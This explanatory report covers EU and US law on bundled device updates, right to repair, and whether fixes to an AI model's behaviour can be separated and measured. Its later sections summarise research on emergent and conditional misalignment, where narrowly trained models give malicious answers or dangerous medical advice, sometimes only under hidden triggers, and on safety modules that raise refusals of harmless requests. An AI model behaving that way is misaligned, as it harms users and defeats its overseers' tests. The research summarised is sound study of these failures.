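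On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive behind these rules with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal keeps the existing prohibitions and adds rules on dark patterns, which are screens designed to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Its explanatory memorandum also lists "fairness in contracts", to the extent that unfair contract practices count as commercial practices towards consumers.

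Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The current EU ban with similar wording covers only online platforms. An update screen on a television or in a companion app would probably count as an online interface, which would make a screen like Roku's, with "agree" as the only button, an obvious target. The Commission could also blacklist specific designs without a new law, such as screens that present a feature update as a security fix.

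Another article would limit sponsored answers by barring traders from targeting advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, including health data. The speaker's maker could not use a parent's questions about a child's fever to choose which medicine brand to promote. It also could not use profiling to target somebody it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. But it would have no duty to collect extra data to find out who is speaking, which weakens that protection in a living room where everybody talks to the same speaker.

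For certain widespread infringements, the Commission itself could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Parliament and the member states haven't taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, so owners can't rely on them yet. A ban on manipulative screens would also help only when the maker asks the owner for something. If a maker switched on sponsored answers from its servers without showing a screen, the change would be illegal only if it broke another rule.

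### American law on unfair and deceptive changes

The United States has no general federal law like the Sale of Goods Directive or the separation rule. Owners mostly depend on state law, as in the lawsuit over Tesla's battery update, and on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC isn't bound by arbitration clauses like the ones Roku's customers accepted, so it can go to court when those customers can't.

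A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A true bundle fits the requirement that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury well, because owners can avoid the unwanted change only by leaving a security hole open. Substantial injury is harder to show for a few advertisements than for a lost feature or secret data collection. The maker would also point to benefits such as a lower purchase price.

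The FTC's case against the television maker Vizio comes closest to the subject. From 2014 Vizio's televisions recorded what people watched, second by second, and the company sold the data. Vizio also installed the tracking software remotely on sets it had already sold. The setting that controlled the tracking was called "Smart Interactivity", which gave owners little idea of what it did. In 2017 Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to the FTC and New Jersey, delete much of the data and get express consent before collecting more. The FTC objected to the secret tracking, so the case doesn't show whether Vizio could have openly made tracking a condition of future updates.

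In 2016, FTC staff looked into Nest, a sister company of Google, for switching off the servers behind the Revolv hub, which left the $300 device for controlling lights and locks completely unusable. The staff closed the inquiry, partly because Nest was giving refunds, but warned that disabling a product people had paid for could be an unfair practice.

In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies, particularly AI companies, against quietly rewriting their terms. A company that had promised to protect people's data could break the law if it began sharing that data or training AI on it and announced this only through a discreet, retroactive change to its privacy policy. In November, FTC staff reported that they had found no statement of how long updates would last on the web pages for 163 of 184 connected products, nearly 89%. They said that this omission could break the federal warranty law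 for products with a written warranty, and that a maker could also be acting deceptively if it suggested a product would stay usable for longer than it did.

Neither document is a binding rule, and neither required makers to separate fixes from other changes. A maker that states plainly in its terms that future updates may add advertisements has a good defense against a charge of deception, though perhaps not against one of unfairness.

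A later settlement shows that the FTC can require a company to give customers a clear way to decline. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. It must now show customers a clear button for declining Prime. The case rested partly on a law about online subscriptions, and Congress has passed no similar law for software updates.

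### Harm after an owner refuses a fix

Refusing a safety fix raises product liability questions when someone gets hurt. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, victims of defective products can claim compensation from companies for injury, damage to private property and lost private data without having to prove negligence. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

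Under the old rules, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the update or its absence was within the maker's control. In an example from the preamble, the absence is outside the maker's control because the maker supplied a safety update and the owner didn't install it.

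Refusing the patch doesn't simply transfer the risk to the owner, because the timing of the defect matters. The invented speaker left the factory without the length check that would have kept strangers out, so it was arguably defective from the first day. Offering a patch later doesn't by itself end the maker's responsibility for an original defect. How the owner's refusal affects the claim then depends on who was hurt.

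| Situation | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| The maker never supplied a necessary safety update | The maker is liable |
| The update itself made the product dangerous | The maker is liable |
| The product became unsafe after the sale and the owner refused the fix | The maker is probably not liable |
| The product was defective when sold, and the owner refused the fix and was hurt | The maker is liable, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the owner was negligent |
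| The product was defective when sold, the owner refused the fix and a visitor was hurt | The maker is liable to the visitor in full |

The last row follows from a rule that another person's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes a victim. A visitor whose hand was burned by a heater, for example, didn't choose to skip the update. In the third row, the visitor may have to claim against the owner instead, under national negligence law, which few owners are likely to consider when they dismiss an update notice.

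A court also has to decide whether the owner was negligent to refuse. Ignoring a plain warning that a heater could catch fire would probably be negligent. Negligence is less obvious if the maker described the package as "improvements and bug fixes" and put advertisements in it. The directive doesn't make bundling an excuse for refusing, but a maker that wants to blame the owner would have a stronger case if it had supplied the fix separately and named the danger.

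These rules do little about botnets. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and money lost because a website was offline doesn't count as damage. A company attacked by a botnet of 100,000 unpatched speakers would have to rely on national law and either prove that the maker was at fault or find the speakers' owners and prove that they were.

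## Right to repair and fixes made without the maker

Instead of relying on consumer law, some owners change the software themselves, or ask a repair shop or volunteer project to do it. In principle, this gives them the security fix without the unwanted changes. On the invented speaker, for example, somebody adds the five-line length check to version 11, and the owner never installs the sponsored answers.

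### What an outside fix needs

The repairer first needs access to the device's software. This is easy on a PC, which runs almost any program its owner installs. A speaker has no keyboard or screen, so the repairer may have to open the case and connect wires to the contacts the factory used for testing.

The next obstacle is the signature check. In many products, a chip holding the maker's public key checks the first program that starts, and each program then checks the next. A changed program fails the check and won't run. Some makers offer an official way around this, such as Google, which lets owners of many Pixel phones unlock the startup software, though this erases the phone's data. Without such an option, the repairer needs a security flaw. The flaw that change A fixes might work, since it lets outsiders run their own programs on the speaker. An owner who wants control of the speaker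 then has a reason to leave a dangerous flaw unfixed, especially if the maker blocks rollback.

The repairer also needs access to the program's code. Adding a length check and rebuilding the program is routine with the source code, the text that programmers write. Without it, the repairer has to write a binary patch, which means finding the faulty instructions in the finished program and making it run a short added check at that point. The company 0patch sells such patches for Windows, including versions Microsoft no longer supports. Its software changes the running program in memory and leaves Microsoft's signed files unchanged, but a repairer couldn't install similar software on a locked speaker.

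Finally, somebody has to keep fixing new flaws. OpenWrt, a volunteer project that makes replacement software for home routers, relies heavily on open-source components that other people maintain. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act should help such projects a little. Under Article 13, as adopted, a maker that develops a fix for a flaw in a component must share the relevant code or documentation with whoever maintains that component. If the speaker's network code came from an open-source project, the project would receive the length check and could publish it. Volunteers still can't easily repair the closed drivers that chip companies supply, and a speaker that sold 20,000 units may never attract any volunteers.

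### The American ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to people repairing products they own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can adopt temporary exemptions. The current ones took effect in October 2024, and several matter for connected products:

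| Exemption | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | Doesn't cover modification in general |
| Voice assistant devices | Installing other software and removing software | No access to other copyrighted works |
| Smart televisions | Installing other software | Doesn't mention removing software |
| Cars, boats and farm vehicles | Repair and lawful modification | The owner must still obey other laws, such as emissions rules |
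| Security research | Testing, investigating and correcting flaws in good faith | The work must avoid harm to the public |
| 3D printers | Using other companies' printing materials | Covers only 3D printers |

The exemption for voice assistants helps the owner of the hypothetical speaker because it covers removing software as well as adding it. The general repair exemption helps less. It defines repair as making a device work to its original specifications and any authorised changes to them. The owner could argue that removing the sponsored answers restores the original speaker, but the maker would reply that its update was an authorised change.

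The exemptions are also narrow. *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (Weinberg, 2026) reported that nobody opposed renewing the exemption for 3D printers. That exemption does not help HP printer owners who want to use another company's toner.

A more serious weakness is that the exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock. Section 1201 separately bans supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose, and the Librarian can't lift that ban. An owner may have a legal right to break the lock on a speaker, but few owners could write the program needed to do it, and a company that sells one risks a lawsuit.

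The exemptions don't extend far into AI behaviour either. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which might have covered someone testing whether an assistant gives dangerous medical advice. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said that the research fell outside section 1201 and that the decision wasn't a judgement on the research itself.

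The next review is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the office received 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing all but one of the exemptions until October 2030. The office grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March 2027.

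*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that one of the ten classes would let owners break the digital locks on smart televisions to remove automatic content recognition, software that identifies what people are watching. That would fill the gap in the television exemption.

The exemption that lost its automatic renewal is for repairing medical devices. Manufacturers argued that their servicing software is a separate work from the software that runs the machine, has its own locks, and is licensed and sold separately. The dispute doesn't involve household products, but a speaker maker could make the same argument if it put its repair tools in a separate, paid program. Gayed reported that on 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the manufacturers' lawsuit against the exemption, which remains in force until October 2027.

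### Error 53 and the laws on repair

A successful repair can still fail at the next update. In 2015 and early 2016, some owners of the iPhone 6 and 6 Plus had an outside shop replace the home button, which contained the fingerprint sensor. Their phones often worked normally for months. When the owners then installed a new version of iOS, the phones detected that the sensor didn't match their other parts and stopped working entirely, showing the message "Error 53". The owners also lost any data they hadn't backed up.

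Apple first described the check as protection against a malicious sensor. In February 2016 it apologised, said the check was a factory test that should never have affected customers, and released software that made the phones work again. Fingerprint recognition stayed off on phones with third-party sensors. Apple could therefore have dealt with the risk from the start by disabling only the sensor.

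Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Apple in 2017. In 2018, a court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million for telling at least 275 customers that they had no right to a remedy because somebody else had repaired their device. The penalty was for those statements, so the case didn't decide whether a maker may release an update that disables repaired phones.

The US states of New York, Minnesota and California require makers of many electronic products to give owners and independent shops access to parts, tools and documents for repair. New York lets makers withhold passwords and other means of overriding security features. Oregon went further in 2024 by restricting parts pairing, the use of software to tie a part to one device. On covered products, makers may not use pairing to stop a working replacement part from functioning, reduce the device's performance or display misleading warnings.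 Similar restrictions took effect in Colorado and Washington in January 2026.

These laws would help people like the Error 53 owners, but they do little about bundles. They mostly give owners the means of repair that the maker already provides to its authorised shops. If those shops can install only version 12, with the sponsored answers, the owner can't demand anything else. States also can't override section 1201, although owners don't need to break a digital lock if the maker has to supply a repair tool.

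The EU's *Directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024) has applied since 31 July 2026. Article 5(6) forbids manufacturers to use contract terms, hardware or software that "impede the repair" of listed products. Manufacturers also can't stop independent repairers from fitting second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet safety and intellectual property law. They can't refuse to repair a product just because somebody else has worked on it.

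The list covers phones, tablets, televisions and other displays, refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers, tumble dryers, vacuum cleaners, welding equipment, servers, and products containing certain batteries, such as electric bicycles. Space heaters were added in July, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. Smart speakers, printers and cars aren't on the list.

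The exception in Article 5(6) is broad. A manufacturer can keep a restriction if "legitimate and objective factors" justify it, including the protection of intellectual property, and could also cite security. Under these rules, Apple would have a fair argument for switching off an unknown fingerprint sensor but would struggle to justify disabling the phone.

The directive also applies only to defects. A security hole in a television is arguably a defect, but an advertisement that appears as the maker intended is hard to call one. An owner who removes the advertisement is modifying the television, and the directive gives no right to do that.

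An older EU law is more useful to someone writing a binary patch. Interpreting it in *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn the finished program back into code a programmer can read) to correct errors that affect how it works. A contract can set conditions on error correction but can't rule it out altogether. The length check would probably qualify. But the ruling doesn't oblige the maker to let the speaker run the corrected program.

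### Does opening a device make it less secure?

Makers object that attackers can also use any way past a lock. A thief could use an unlocking tool to sell a stolen phone, and an abusive partner could use one to install spyware. When Oregon was considering its law, Apple testified that the limits on parts pairing would force it to accept parts of unknown origin, weakening security and privacy. The risk can also extend beyond the household, because an owner who replaces the speaker's software and then stops updating it leaves an unpatched device on the internet.

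Repair advocates, including the security specialists in the group Securepairs, reply that attackers don't need repair manuals because they mostly break into devices through weak passwords and flaws in the maker's own software. The FTC examined the makers' justifications for repair restrictions in *Nixing the Fix* (2021), a report to Congress, and found "scant evidence" for them.

Right-to-repair advocates are more convincing about manuals and spare parts than about signature checks, which do stop some attacks. But a maker can keep the checks and still let the owner turn them off, as Google does on the Pixel. On a smart speaker, the owner could do this with a button inside the case that also erases the device and makes it announce at startup that its software is unofficial. Such a button would be of little use to a remote attacker. It wouldn't resolve the worry about abandoned devices, but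 that worry applies equally to products whose makers have stopped supporting them.

### Owners who cleaned up their televisions

In October 2026 a developer in India who goes by Gathin got tired of his parents' Xiaomi television, which showed an advertisement before anyone could reach Netflix. He gave the model number to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. *Claude Code Stripped the Ads Off a Xiaomi TV in 90 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent took about 90 minutes to find the television on the home Wi-Fi, switch off 25 Xiaomi software packages and write a simpler home screen. Gathin published his instructions as CleanYourTV. A few thousand people used them within two days, and by late November the project had tested setups for 107 models from 37 brands.

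Huxiu's *一位开发者让电视服用了Claude，这是它系统发生的变化* (2026) describes a similar project, TV Detox, by the YouTuber Ansub Khan. It reports that Khan's own television had about 370 megabytes of free memory before the clean-up and at least 600 afterwards.

Both projects use the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that lets a computer send commands to an Android device once the owner has allowed it in the settings. The packages stay in the television's signed software but no longer run. Neither project has to defeat a signature check, so the owners probably don't need an exemption from section 1201 either.

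This lets an owner install the maker's whole update, security fixes included, and then switch off the unwanted parts, which comes close to unbundling the update. It works only where the maker built the advertising as a separate component and left the debugging tool available. A later update may switch the packages back on, so the owner has to check after each one. An owner or AI agent who disables the updater by mistake will also stop receiving security fixes.

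Mehta (2026), in *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?*, lists other risks. One person reported that their television stopped working, and another got stuck halfway through changing a Fire TV stick. Khan cleaned up his own television, but the claim that TV Detox works on Android versions 9 to 14 rests on tests with emulators, programs that imitate a television. AI-written code may have security holes of its own, and the developers may soon abandon their projects. Samsung and LG sets, which don't run Android, are harder to change. Mehta also warns that any tampering voids the warranty, but in the EU a seller remains liable for a screen fault that the owner's software didn't cause.

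Leaving the debugging tool on can endanger other people too. In January 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that Kimwolf, a botnet related to Aisuru, had infected more than two million devices. Many were cheap Android television boxes that accepted debugging commands without the owner's approval. Most well-known brands require the owner to approve each new computer on-screen, which makes this attack much harder, but turning debugging off after the clean-up is still sensible.

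Makers have a financial reason to resist owners removing advertisements. According to Huxiu, Roku made a gross loss of $82 million on hardware in 2025 and a gross profit of $2.16 billion on its platform, which includes advertising. If most owners removed the advertisements, new televisions would probably cost more. A few thousand enthusiasts won't have that effect, but AI agents have made removal much easier for everyone else. Makers could respond by closing off the debugging tool. Amazon already prevents owners from replacing the home screen on Fire TV devices.

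### When the assistant runs on the maker's servers

The television tools can't remove advertisements inside streaming apps because, as Huxiu notes, changes to the television's system software don't affect them. The problem is worse for the invented speaker. A repairer with full control of the device could install the length check and perhaps block some data collection, but the sponsored answers would still arrive from the data centre already mixed into the assistant's speech. The repairer would also have no access to the weights, system prompt or filters.

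Recital 61 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act touches on this problem, but only once support has ended. It says makers "should consider releasing the source code", either to the public or to a company that commits to continuing the security fixes, but it does not require them to. Makers who choose a company can keep the code secret by contract. The suggestion arguably covers server programs that the maker wrote itself, since the Act can count such "remote data processing solutions" as part of the product. It is doubtful that model weights count as source code, and a maker that rents its model from an AI company has no weights to release.

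Partial releases can still be useful. In January 2026 Bose, which was about to shut down the online service behind its SoundTouch speakers, published documentation of the commands the speakers accept so that other developers could write apps to control them. That was enough for speakers, which mainly play music, but the owner of an AI assistant would also need a replacement for the system that answers questions.

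The owner could connect the speaker to a different assistant, such as a model with freely available weights running on a home computer. The US exemption for voice assistants appears to allow this. Switching would permanently remove changes C and D, because the maker would no longer control the voice or the answers. The owner would also lose change B (the safer answers about medicine) and every later behaviour fix from the maker. Someone in the household would then have to check whether the new model's answers include dangerous doses, and correct the model if they do.

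## Whether a fix to an AI model's behaviour can be separated

Neither a speaker maker nor an owner running a model at home can correct the model's dangerous medicine answers (change B on the invented speaker) the way an engineer fixes network code. Nobody wrote the dangerous dose into the model, so there are no faulty lines to correct.

### Why a model has no line to replace

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, mostly words or parts of words. For each piece, it turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with billions of weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. It uses largely the same weights whether the question is about paracetamol or football.

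A training program sets the values of the weights. For each example text, it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make the correct next piece of text more or less likely, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that piece more likely. By the end, what the model has learned about paracetamol is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Teaching it a safer dose requires further adjustments, each of which can alter answers that have nothing to do with medicine.

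But a maker doesn't have to touch the weights to change an assistant's behaviour. There are roughly six methods, listed here from the most separable to the least:

| Method | What the maker changes | What else may change | Could an owner switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | A separate check on questions or answers | Harmless answers that the filter blocks by mistake | Yes, and the old answers come back exactly |
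| System prompt | A few sentences of standing instructions | Tone and caution on other subjects | Yes, if the maker keeps both versions of the prompt |
| Add-on module | A small set of extra numbers used alongside the weights | Refusals and some skills | Yes, by running the model without the module |
| Direct edit of weights | A chosen group of existing weights | Anything else those weights help with | Only if the maker keeps the old values |
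| Further training | Potentially every weight | Potentially any answer | Only if the maker keeps the old model running |
| Replacement | The whole model | Nearly everything | Only if the maker keeps the old model running |

The last column shows what is technically possible, but the owner of a speaker whose model runs in a data centre gets a switch only if the maker provides one.

A filter could make change B without changing the model. It would look for medicine names and amounts in each finished answer, compare them with a table of safe doses, and replace a dangerous answer with advice to ask a pharmacist. The filter will sometimes replace an appropriate answer, for example when a vet asks about a horse, and it will miss a dose that the assistant describes as "two of the white tablets".

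A system prompt is almost as easy to separate but less reliable. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "Generate safe responses" to models that readily produced abusive text. The share of test prompts that drew at least one toxic response fell from 92.5% to 83.1% on Meta's Llama 2, but rose from 85.8% to 89.1% on Llama 3.

Longer and better prompts can do much more, but their effect may fade during a conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found in *Constitutional adapters* that a safety prompt worked well against several standard tricks for getting harmful answers. When they put long stretches of text from old books between the prompt and the trick, the protection weakened until the model did worse than with no safety prompt. A household that talks to its speaker all evening could have this problem unless the maker repeats the instructions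 from time to time.

### Counting the answers that get worse

To judge whether a fix changed only what it was meant to change, a maker has to test questions that the fix isn't about. The regression rate measures how many correct answers the update spoiled:

regression rate = prompts answered correctly before and wrongly after ÷ all test prompts × 100

Suppose the speaker's maker tests both models on 1,000 household questions. The old model answers 700 correctly and the new one 750, so average accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If only 600 of those 750 are questions the old model also got right, the new model gets 100 questions wrong that the old one answered correctly, a regression rate of 10%. The speaker is then worse for an owner who asks one of those 100 questions every morning, even though its average accuracy has risen.

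Real updates can correct some answers while breaking others. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted successive versions of several models to the same tasks and compared their answers one by one. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, Llama 1 scored 72.74% and Llama 2 scored 72.91%. Between the two versions, 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right. *MUSCLE* also argues that a new wrong answer can be more annoying than a familiar one, because people learn to work around a product's usual mistakes.

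Newer hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers, vary widely in how many correct answers an update turns wrong. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how well a passage of text answers a search query, and checked the grades against human ones. They changed only the model, not the instructions. Moving from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong, while moving from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini did so for 28.0%. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points, which is only possible if the 28.0% is a share of all the grades. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades wrong.

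The same update had a different effect when other instructions made the model work through a list of questions before grading. The regression rate was 11.5%, and average accuracy rose. A speaker maker that swaps in a new model may therefore also have to rewrite and retest its system prompt, including any sentences added to fix the old model's behaviour.

Makers would benefit from knowing in advance which answers an update is likely to spoil. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer, across several updates and six tests. In one of their examples, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The paper counts regressions only among the prompts that the old model got right, which would make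 the rate in the household example 14.3% instead of 10%.

No single warning sign worked for every task and update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This corrected some answers but lost others that the new model would have got right. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points (about three problems) on a test of 164 programming problems.

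### Limiting how far the model moves

A maker can also try to prevent side effects during training. One approach is to look for weights that make the following total as small as possible:

L_fix(θ) + λ · E_x[KL(p_old(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))]

- **θ** stands for all the weights of the model in training.
- **L_fix(θ)** measures how badly the model with those weights does on the examples of the fix, such as questions about doses. Zero would be perfect.
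- **x** is a prompt unrelated to the fix, and **E_x** means the average over many such prompts.
- **p_old(·|x)** is the list of probabilities that the old model gives to the possible answers to x, and **p_θ(·|x)** is the same list for the model in training.
- **KL**, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two lists are. It is zero if they are identical.
- **λ** is a number the maker chooses. A larger λ makes changes to unrelated answers count for more.

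The KL term for one prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's old probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its old probability to its new one. Suppose somebody asks the speaker whether penguins can fly, and the old model answers no with 90% probability and yes with 10%. If a new model answers no with 60% probability and yes with 40%, its KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226. If it answers no with 85% probability, its KL is about 0.011.

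Suppose the candidate with the larger shift has learned the dose examples better, with an L_fix of 0.10 against 0.20, and that penguins are the only unrelated subject. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.123 and 0.201, so training favours the candidate with the larger shift. If λ is 1, they are 0.326 and 0.211, and training favours the other one. In choosing λ, the maker has to decide how much damage to unrelated answers to accept for a better fix.

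A stricter version would limit regressions instead of penalizing them. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), earlier researchers formulated the problem by requiring the regression rate to be zero or below a fixed figure, then relaxed this requirement into a penalty during training.

Echterhoff and colleagues used a related penalty to train a small module for the new model. The module pulled the model's predictions towards the old model's where they were wrong, and towards the ordinary new model's where they were right. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the regression rate from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The method worked best when the two versions were about equally good. For one update between Microsoft's Phi models, regressions rose slightly. Pulling a model towards its predecessor may also preserve the predecessor's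 biases, a risk the researchers mention but did not test.

It is also uncertain how well KL predicts the damage. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL, measured on the task the model was learning, reliably predicted how much the model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and the loss of other skills, which would explain about a quarter of the variation. The average KL can also be small even when the answers to a few rare prompts have changed drastically. The penalty covers only the prompts the maker thought to include, so if none of them is about pet medicine, the fix can spoil answers on that subject without raising the penalty.

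### Patches that can be removed

An add-on module leaves the original weights alone, so removing it restores the old model exactly. Arif and colleagues built one that they compare to a software patch. It is a block of numbers that the model processes before the user's text, in the same form as 50 extra pieces of text, though the numbers don't correspond to actual words. They collected answers from a safer model and adjusted the block until the faulty model imitated those answers, then trained the block further on pairs of safe and toxic answers.

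For a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, the patch takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model. The team tested three models on prompts that tend to provoke abuse and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

| Model | Prompts with a toxic response, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 92.5% → 18.3% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
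| Llama 3, 8B | 85.8% → 23.3% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya 23, 8B | 88.3% → 1.7% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

For the two Llama models, this is close to what an owner would want from a separate fix. Aya became almost perfectly polite but lost more than five points of general knowledge. By the paper's measure, all three patched models also produced less fluent text.

The patches interfered with each other when combined. On Llama 2, a patch against toxic language left 43% of prompts with a toxic response in this test. Adding a second patch, against gender bias, raised this to 83%. Averaging the two patches gave 100%, the same as with no patch. Of the methods that covered both problems, training a single patch on each in turn worked best, at 58%. The paper concludes that simply joining patches combines their effects, but the 83% result supports that poorly. A maker that lets owners pick patches individually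 would have to test the combinations, as with any other set of optional changes.

Another kind of module, a low-rank adapter, adds a small correction to the weights themselves. A model stores its weights in large tables, and one table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter's correction is the product of two thin tables, for example one with four columns and one with four rows, which together hold only 32,768 numbers. The model then uses

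W + α · B · A

where W is the original table, B and A are the thin ones, and α sets the strength. At α = 0 the correction disappears, and at α = 0.5 it has half its normal size, so an adapter can have a dial as well as a switch.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested how such a dial might work for safety. They had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents in which an AI assistant follows the principles Anthropic has published for Claude, and a matching set about careful work, with nothing about values. They trained one adapter on each set, then subtracted the careful-work adapter from the principles adapter to cancel out effects of style and format.

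On a model with four billion weights, the resulting modules stopped about 30 percentage points more of the attempts to draw out harmful answers over several turns. They also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in tests for excessive caution, and made it somewhat worse at programming and using software tools. Lowering the modules' strength reduced both the protection and the unnecessary refusals. On the speaker, a household with a nurse could therefore choose a lower setting for medical caution than a household with teenagers.

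The modules trained only on careful work made the model easier to manipulate, although their training documents contained nothing harmful. If this also happens in commercial products, a maker that retrains its assistant to sound friendlier could accidentally weaken an earlier safety fix. It would have to retest the safety fix after adding the new tone, even if it had built the two separately.

Sometimes a removable module isn't strong enough to correct a model's behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model with 70 billion weights whose rate of harmful or hostile answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Adjusting the model's internal calculations towards honesty as it ran lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the version of the method. A maker would still need to repair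 the model itself.

### Small lessons with wide effects

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without telling the user about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when asked about other subjects, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had been in the training examples. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects.

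*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training on 6,000 examples of insecure code is enough to make a model generally malicious. When the training examples presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared, so the code itself doesn't seem to cause it. One explanation, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that becoming generally malicious is an easier and more stable solution for the model than being malicious only about code.

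Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they have supported competing theories with different data and models, so nobody can yet test one theory against another. The measured rate of misalignment also shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad effect, which has appeared in many models and kinds of training data.

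These experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but they taught models something bad, while a behaviour fix is meant to teach something good. They don't show that training a speaker to give safe doses would make it malicious. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) is a little closer to what a maker might do, since it studies training a model in one deliberately chosen, narrow opinion. That model also picked up a broader ideology that nobody had asked for.

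More typical side effects of safety training are smaller. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that safety training often made models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Further training on the models' own answers eliminated the extra refusals in one family of models and reduced them in others. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a method that trained models in stages cut harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points, but scores on MMLU, a test covering many subjects, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with the standard method. Most owners would probably accept that loss for safer answers about medicine, though a three-point drop could affect the subject somebody uses the speaker for.

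The order in which an AI model learns two behaviours can affect the result, whereas two unrelated patches to ordinary code usually give the same result in either order. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse dangerous requests and to say when they didn't know something. The models lost much of their general ability when they learned to refuse dangerous requests first, but kept it when the order was reversed.

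Developers can avoid side effects in at least some settings. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety measures barely reduced a model's abilities, and sometimes improved them, when developers built them into its original training. A maker can use this approach for its next model, but can't go back and apply it to one that is already in people's homes.

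#### When a repair only hides the fault

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether further training on good examples could undo emergent misalignment. They took models trained on insecure code and gave them up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models then behaved well on the standard test questions, but the bad behaviour came back when the researchers asked for answers in the form of code.

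Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt told it to reply in code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. When a user mentioned being bored on a trip, the model gave no misaligned answers if it was a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned if it was a fishing trip.

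A maker could therefore retrain its model, find no dangerous doses in its tests, and still have a speaker that gives them when a question resembles the original bad data. Directly changing selected weights after training may not help either, since the persona study found that such edits left the bad disposition in place. Blocking one particular pattern of internal activity throughout training worked better, reducing misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Arif and colleagues also regard edits to individual parts of a network as brittle, though they were arguing for their own method.

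### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

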